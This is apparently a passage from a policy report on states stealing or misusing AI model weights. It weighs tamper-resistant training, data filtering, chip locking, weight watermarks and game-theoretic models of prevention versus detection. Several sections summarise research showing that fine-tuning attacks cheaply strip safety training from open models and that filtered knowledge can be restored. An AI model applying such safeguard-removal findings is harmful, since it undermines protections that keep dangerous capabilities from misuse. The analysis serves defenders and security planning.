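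Chinese military buyers have since turned to Chinese models. Reuters found a dozen army tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools in six months. That is a small number for a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day, but the count covers only public notices.

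Fear of another exposure probably had little to do with the change. DeepSeek's models were newer and more capable, and Chinese researchers had complained that Llama was trained on too little Chinese text. An army that fine-tunes DeepSeek's models doesn't break Meta's terms. China therefore has less to gain from breaching an American licence than in 2024, unless the licensed model is much more capable than any Chinese model it can download.

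ChatBIT, like most other known cases, came to light because the people involved published their work. Recorded Future relied on papers, patent applications, procurement records and contractors' claims. These sources reveal a lot about researchers who want credit and companies that want contracts, but very little about a unit that fine-tunes a model in secret.

### Building the restriction into the weights

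Since the holder can ignore a licence, developers have tried to make the weights resist forbidden changes. Tamper-resistant training aims to make removing a safeguard take almost as much work as training the model again. One method simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model until it withstands them.

So far these defences have worked poorly. Their inventors often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps, each one a small adjustment of the weights. An attacker might break even a defence that lasted thousands of steps in a few minutes, for tens of dollars.

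*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this by trying the same nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, including some that other researchers had hardened against it. For every model, at least one attack undid much of the safety training without greatly reducing the model's general ability. Most of the models were small, but early trials on two larger ones gave similar results.

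Filtering the training data has worked better. If a developer removes material on a dangerous subject before training, the model never learns it, and an attacker has no hidden knowledge to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach on dangerous biology, and its models appeared to resist a larger amount of hostile fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. Tse and colleagues count filtering among the most durable defences now available.

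Filtering has important gaps, though. A filtered model can still answer a dangerous question if the user gives it a textbook that contains the answer. Filtering seems to work best when the developer removes a whole scientific field, and Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one version of it did little for gpt-oss. Filtering is particularly awkward for hacking, because network defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

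A state is also the opponent best able to restore the knowledge that filtering removes. It has weapons scientists, professional hackers and secret documents to train on, whereas a lone criminal might struggle to collect enough material. ChatBIT's developers assembled their own military data because Llama knew too little about the subject, and with a filtered model they would have had to add more. Filtering could still lower *V* if collecting the data took months, since another open model might have caught up by then.

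### Locking the weights to a chip

A developer that doesn't publish its weights can try to let a foreign government run the model but not read the weights. With hardware locking, the model runs only on particular secure chips. The developer could encrypt the weights for those chips, which would run only versions the developer had signed. The government could then use the model but couldn't fine-tune it without the developer's permission. The chips could also send a signed report of the hash of whatever they were running, so an inspector in another country could check whether the model had been changed.

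Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether hardware locking is practical, partly because it needs specialised equipment. Locking is also harder here than in a developer's own data centre, where guards keep attackers away from the chips. The state is the possible attacker, and it owns the building and can spend months taking apart chips that weren't designed to resist physical tampering.

The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the priorities for AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Both descriptions focus on what engineers still need to design, build or deploy, so a developer that installs a frontier model in a foreign data centre today can't count on a finished product to protect the weights.

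Two other methods let the developer keep some control. In a split deployment, some of the model's layers stay on the developer's servers, so the holder can't run the model alone. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing portions, and nobody knows how much harder this becomes with larger ones. Constant traffic between the holder and the developer's servers also slows the model, and an intelligence agency would hardly accept relying on a foreign company's servers for its work.

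The other method, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer run a model while the weights stay encrypted. Only the developer can prepare the questions, so it can refuse to serve a holder that breaks the terms. Existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a frontier model has.

A secure module that can be opened may still deter a state if opening it always leaves a mark, because inspectors who find a broken module have evidence of a breach even if they never see the altered model. Nuclear inspectors use seals in much the same way. Inspectors wouldn't have to check every module if a modest rise in the chance of exposure is enough to deter a breach. But once a state gets the weights out, it can copy them as often as it likes, and the developer is in the same position as if the state had stolen them.

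## How to divide effort between prevention and later detection

Developers and governments can spend additional money and staff time on making weights harder to copy or on finding and punishing thieves afterwards. Nobody has measured how effective either approach is, but the worked example allows a rough comparison for a state that plans to use a stolen model in secret.

### What each improvement buys

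In the example, security affects q, the chance that a theft succeeds, and detection affects the expected penalty, s·d·a·r·L. At the starting values, cutting q by a tenth, from 0.5 to 0.45, lowers the state's payoff of 3.69 by 0.47. Improving any one link in the chain of detection by a tenth lowers it by only 0.03, because a secretive thief expects a penalty of only 0.63 to begin with.

Larger improvements are closer in value. Suppose better security cuts q to 0.2, or suppose instead that secret use surfaces half the time and a response to a proven theft becomes certain.

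| Payoff from secret theft | Present detection (s = 0.1, r = 0.5) | Better detection and response (s = 0.5, r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Present security (q = 0.5) | 3.69 | 0.85 |
| Better security (q = 0.2) | 0.87 | −0.26 |

Either improvement alone removes about three-quarters of the payoff but leaves the theft worthwhile. Both together turn it into a loss.

Theft is profitable only if the model's net value, after subtracting the expected penalty, exceeds C/q, the average cost of obtaining one copy. Better security raises that cost from 2 to 5, and better detection lowers the net value from 9.37 to 3.7. Either measure alone leaves theft profitable, but together they make it unprofitable because the cost of 5 exceeds the net value of 3.7. Each measure also reduces how much the other has to achieve. With better detection, security has to lower q only to 0.27, instead of 0.107.

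Prevention and detection also overlap, because a government can punish only a thief who got the file. Better detection lowers the state's payoff by about 2.8 when q is 0.5 but by only 1.1 when q is 0.2. The two measures reinforce each other in pushing the state to give up, but together they lower the payoff by less than the sum of their separate effects.

The result also depends on V, the value of secret use. With these improvements, stopping the theft takes both measures only if V is between 8.3 and 11.3. Better detection alone would stop it if V were 8, and both measures together would fail if V were 12.

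The better detection in the table is also probably unachievable. Secret use seems to have less than a 10% chance of becoming known within six months, and the American response to distillation gives no reason to expect that punishment would be certain. If s rose to 0.2 and r to 0.7, the payoff would fall only to 3.12 with present security and 0.65 with better security.

Better security and better detection can leave a state with similar payoffs from stealing but protect the victim to different degrees. At payoffs of 0.87 and 0.85, the state is willing to steal in both cases, but about two in ten attempts would succeed with better security, compared with about five in ten with better detection. Security can block thefts it fails to deter, while the threat of exposure prevents thefts only through deterrence.

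### A defender who moves first

Majumdar and Chavan analyse a similar choice in their October 2026 model of attacks on AI systems. The model is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. The defender chooses how fast to find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and how fast to repair the system after a break-in. The attacker sees both choices and decides how hard to search for a weakness, paying for the search in advance. If the attacker finds one first, it profits until the defender completes the repair.

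The attacker gives up once the defender's speed of discovery multiplied by its speed of repair reaches a threshold. The threshold rises with the value of a break-in and the attacker's skill, and falls as searching becomes more expensive for the attacker. In the main numerical example, the threshold is 4 and both speeds start at 1, so the defender could deter the attacker by raising either speed to 4 or both to 2.

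Deterrence isn't always worth its price. Depending on costs, the defender does best in one of five ways:

- spending nothing more
- funding only discovery
- funding only repair
- funding both but still facing attacks
- spending just enough to deter.

In one case, each extra unit of discovery speed costs 1.5 and each extra unit of repair speed costs 2. The defender does best by funding both, though the attacker still gets in one time in three. Spending and expected losses then total 3.03, compared with losses of 4 if the defender spends nothing more. Full deterrence would cost 3.43 by the model's formulas, so the defender does better to tolerate some attacks. The numbers are illustrative, and Majumdar and Chavan did not fit them to data on real attacks.

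The model's main assumption that repair ends the attacker's profit fails for weight theft, because the thief still has the file after the developer closes the hole. The profit ends only as the stolen weights go out of date, and the developer can speed that up only slightly by releasing a better AI model. Repair speed is therefore almost fixed, so deterrence depends almost entirely on the speed of discovery. If repair speed stayed at 1 in the case above, deterrence would cost 4.5 instead of 3.43. If the stolen weights never lost their value, no speed of discovery would be enough to deter theft.

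This makes some of the model's results wrong for weight theft. In one experiment with very cheap attacks, the best plan is to spend all the new money on repair. That is sensible for a company trying to stop a malicious prompt from working, but it would do almost nothing for a company whose weights have been stolen. As AI makes attacks cheaper, a developer that followed the model literally would mistakenly shift its budget toward repair.

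A state also differs from the attacker in the model because it can't see all of a developer's defences and may steal for fear of falling behind, even when the expected profit is poor. The model leaves out punishment, but this is easy to add. An expected penalty that halved the attacker's gain would cut the threshold from 4 to 2, so detection after a theft could reduce the cost of the security needed beforehand.

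### Why halfway measures can provoke more attempts

Majumdar and Chavan build on Ebel and Mitra's *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), which adapts a Cold War model of weapons deployment. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the attacker chooses how many attempts to make, and each has the same chance of success. As defences improve from a low level, the attacker at first makes more attempts, then fewer, and finally none. They call the spending on defence needed to stop all attempts the "Price of Deterrence".

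The formula gives a similar result for the secretive thief in the worked example. If the chance of success per attempt fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the thief's optimal number of attempts would rise from about 2.7 to 3.4, but the chance that at least one succeeds would still fall from about 85% to 63%. The thief would give up only when the chance per attempt dropped to about 0.10. So if a developer sees more attacks after improving its security, that doesn't mean the money was wasted.

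In their model, the defender's best choice is to spend enough to deter an attack, spend less than that, or spend nothing. A small change in the system's initial vulnerability can abruptly switch the best choice from one to another. A developer that can't afford to deter a state from stealing its weights may still have good reason to spend on security, because doing so will stop some thefts.

Other models suggest that detection works best when security is already good. *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn, 2025) models a defender who divides a budget between hardening computers and cleaning up those that attackers have taken over. With better sensors, the defender should spend a larger share on hardening, and sensors help most when attackers have a low chance of success. The model, like Majumdar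 and Chavan's, assumes that the defender can clean up after an attack.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) goes further for financial systems, concluding that once attackers are capable enough, the defender should spend its whole fixed budget on prevention. Any spending on detection then increases total risk, because in the paper's model detection deflects attacks in a way that makes extreme losses more likely. This is only an analogy for weight theft, but tracing can have a similar side effect if it leads a thief to use a stolen model for secret hacking instead of selling it.

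### A mark that costs a tenth of a second

Some kinds of detection are so cheap that they take little money away from security. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested a mark that the developer plants in a copy of a model's weights. The mark records when and where the developer made the copy, down to the data centre or server, using 128 bits spread over randomly chosen weights. Computing it took 0.1 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip, once the weights and data were loaded.

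The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of the mark's raw bits were wrong afterward, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. This was light fine-tuning, with less than a quarter of the 5 million tokens used for the finance model in the ATTNDIFF tests. Brown and colleagues marked only one layer and did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark, which a state would certainly make.

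An examiner also needs the weights to read this kind of mark, so the mark can't identify a model behind a website. It would be most useful when investigators recover a file from a breached server or a captured device. But marking a model takes very little computing, and keeping the records safe and checking that the marked model still works properly are likely to take more effort.

Larger projects are harder to compare. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues gave a national deterrence strategy a cost-effectiveness score of 0.18, against 0.03 for a tamper-proof module for weights and 0.02 for confidential computing. Plans for responding to incidents scored 1.00. The score divides a project's importance by the effort it takes and by the number of existing efforts plus one, so it favours neglected work that is easy to do. It doesn't show that deterrence prevents more theft per dollar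 than secure hardware. Writing a strategy takes much less effort than designing a chip, but the score doesn't measure whether a foreign government would believe the strategy.

### Matching the budget to the thief

Whether the next dollar is better spent on prevention or later detection depends on what the thief wants. Suppose a government has only a 10% chance of responding to a proven theft. A commercial thief gains 2 from using the weights secretly and another 5 from using them openly, while an intelligence agency gains 10 from secret use and has no interest in selling. The other values are the same as in the worked example.

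| Thief | Starting payoff | If q falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | If the chance of a response rises from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial thief | 1.87 | 0.15 | Theft no longer pays |
| Intelligence agency | 3.94 | 0.97 | 3.69 |

A more reliable response is enough to deter the commercial thief, because anyone can test a product on sale. Such thieves deserve some attention, because selling access to a stolen model is a more plausible business than Banerjee suggests, at least for a company that already has the chips. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in a chip's memory, points out that a competitor could serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost. Raising the chance of a response fivefold barely changes the agency's payoff, so the next dollar spent against the agency should go to security.

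The right split also depends on whether the model has been released. Before release, a developer can keep the weights in a few places and restrict who uses them, and a thief gains most from using them secretly. Nearly all the money for protecting an unreleased model should therefore go to prevention, with a little spent on putting a mark in each copy.

After release, the weights are more exposed but worth less to a secretive thief. *CloakLM* notes that developers may run them on rented chips and in shared data centres, where the same weights stay in use for millions of requests. The developer still needs good security, but it now makes sense to spend more on lineage tests, market monitoring and marks that distinguish the copies.

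When a foreign government lawfully holds the weights, more security at the developer does not protect them. The money should go to inspections and tamper-evident hardware, since a small increase in the chance of exposure could deter a breach worth little to the state. If the developer plans to release the weights for public download, it can best limit misuse before release, when it decides what to filter from the training data and whether to publish.

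### What detection offers without deterrence

Finding a stolen model can be useful even if the prospect of detection deters no government. First, it helps the developer assess the damage. If a recovered file carries a mark that ties it to one data centre in March, the developer knows which logs to search and which version the thief has. The developer can then test its own copy of that version to learn what the thief can do with it, and governments can warn the owners of the systems most at risk. Brown and colleagues list stronger safeguards and legal remedies among the benefits of knowing where a model came from.

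A match can also justify banning a product that contains stolen weights from a market. The government would not have to prove which state took them, which is one of the hardest steps in punishment. The ban would protect the developer's sales even if the prospect of it had not deterred the theft.

Allied governments need evidence they can check for themselves, and their own laboratories can repeat a lineage test. This might help them agree on joint chip controls or sanctions, even if some would still prefer to keep the cheap model.

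These uses justify keeping a modest detection capability even against intelligence agencies, whose models rarely appear in public, but not taking much money from security, because a damage assessment begins after the weights have been stolen.

### Would tracing make developers careless?

A company that believes it can trace a stolen model might relax its security, because security can slow research a lot. A government could be tempted to neglect prevention too, since announcing penalties is cheaper than paying for secure data centres.

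The worked example shows that the benefit of combining the measures can disappear with quite a small lapse in one of them. With the better detection and response, theft isn't worthwhile for the state at a q of 0.2. If the developer relaxed and q rose to 0.3, the state's payoff would be 0.11, and stealing would be worthwhile again.

It would be better to judge a laboratory's security by tests that give no credit for tracing than to refuse to plant marks, which cost little. Nevo proposes such tests in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would attack strategically important AI systems every three months, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords, and the companies would have to fix the critical weaknesses quickly.

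Detection can also expose carelessness. A company that finds its own mark in a stolen file can no longer believe, or tell its customers, that its defences worked.

### Can prevention arrive in time?

The other objection is that security strong enough to stop a state will come too late. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) argues that secure data centres take years to build while models advance in months. Nevo agreed in 2025 that the United States was years from being able to protect its AI systems against the most capable states. He proposed a two-to-three-year national effort, followed by full-scale facilities costing tens of billions of dollars.

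Once the tools exist, a laboratory would still need time to switch to Security Level 5 (SL5). The Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2025) told the White House in March 2025 that its SL5 Task Force was aiming for one to three months, while IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months. Even three months is half the period in which a stolen model is most valuable.

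Like the task force, Nevo wants developers and the government to prepare the tools now, before they are needed. He suggests starting with small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them. If a model's importance became clear only after training, these facilities could house and protect it in an emergency, long before the full-scale sites were ready.

In the meantime, ordinary measures help, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that coordinated effort could bring some improvements relatively quickly. Cutting q from 0.5 to 0.4 wouldn't deter the state in the example, but it would prevent one theft in every ten attempts.

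Spending the money on detection instead wouldn't avoid the delay, because investigators can't quickly recruit informants inside a secret programme, and a government can't earn a reputation for punishing weight theft in a few months. The quick parts of detection are the preparations a developer has to make before a theft: planting marks, recording the order of the training data, depositing sealed evidence with a neutral laboratory and keeping network logs for years instead of weeks. A developer can start on all of these now, while the secure buildings are still being planned.
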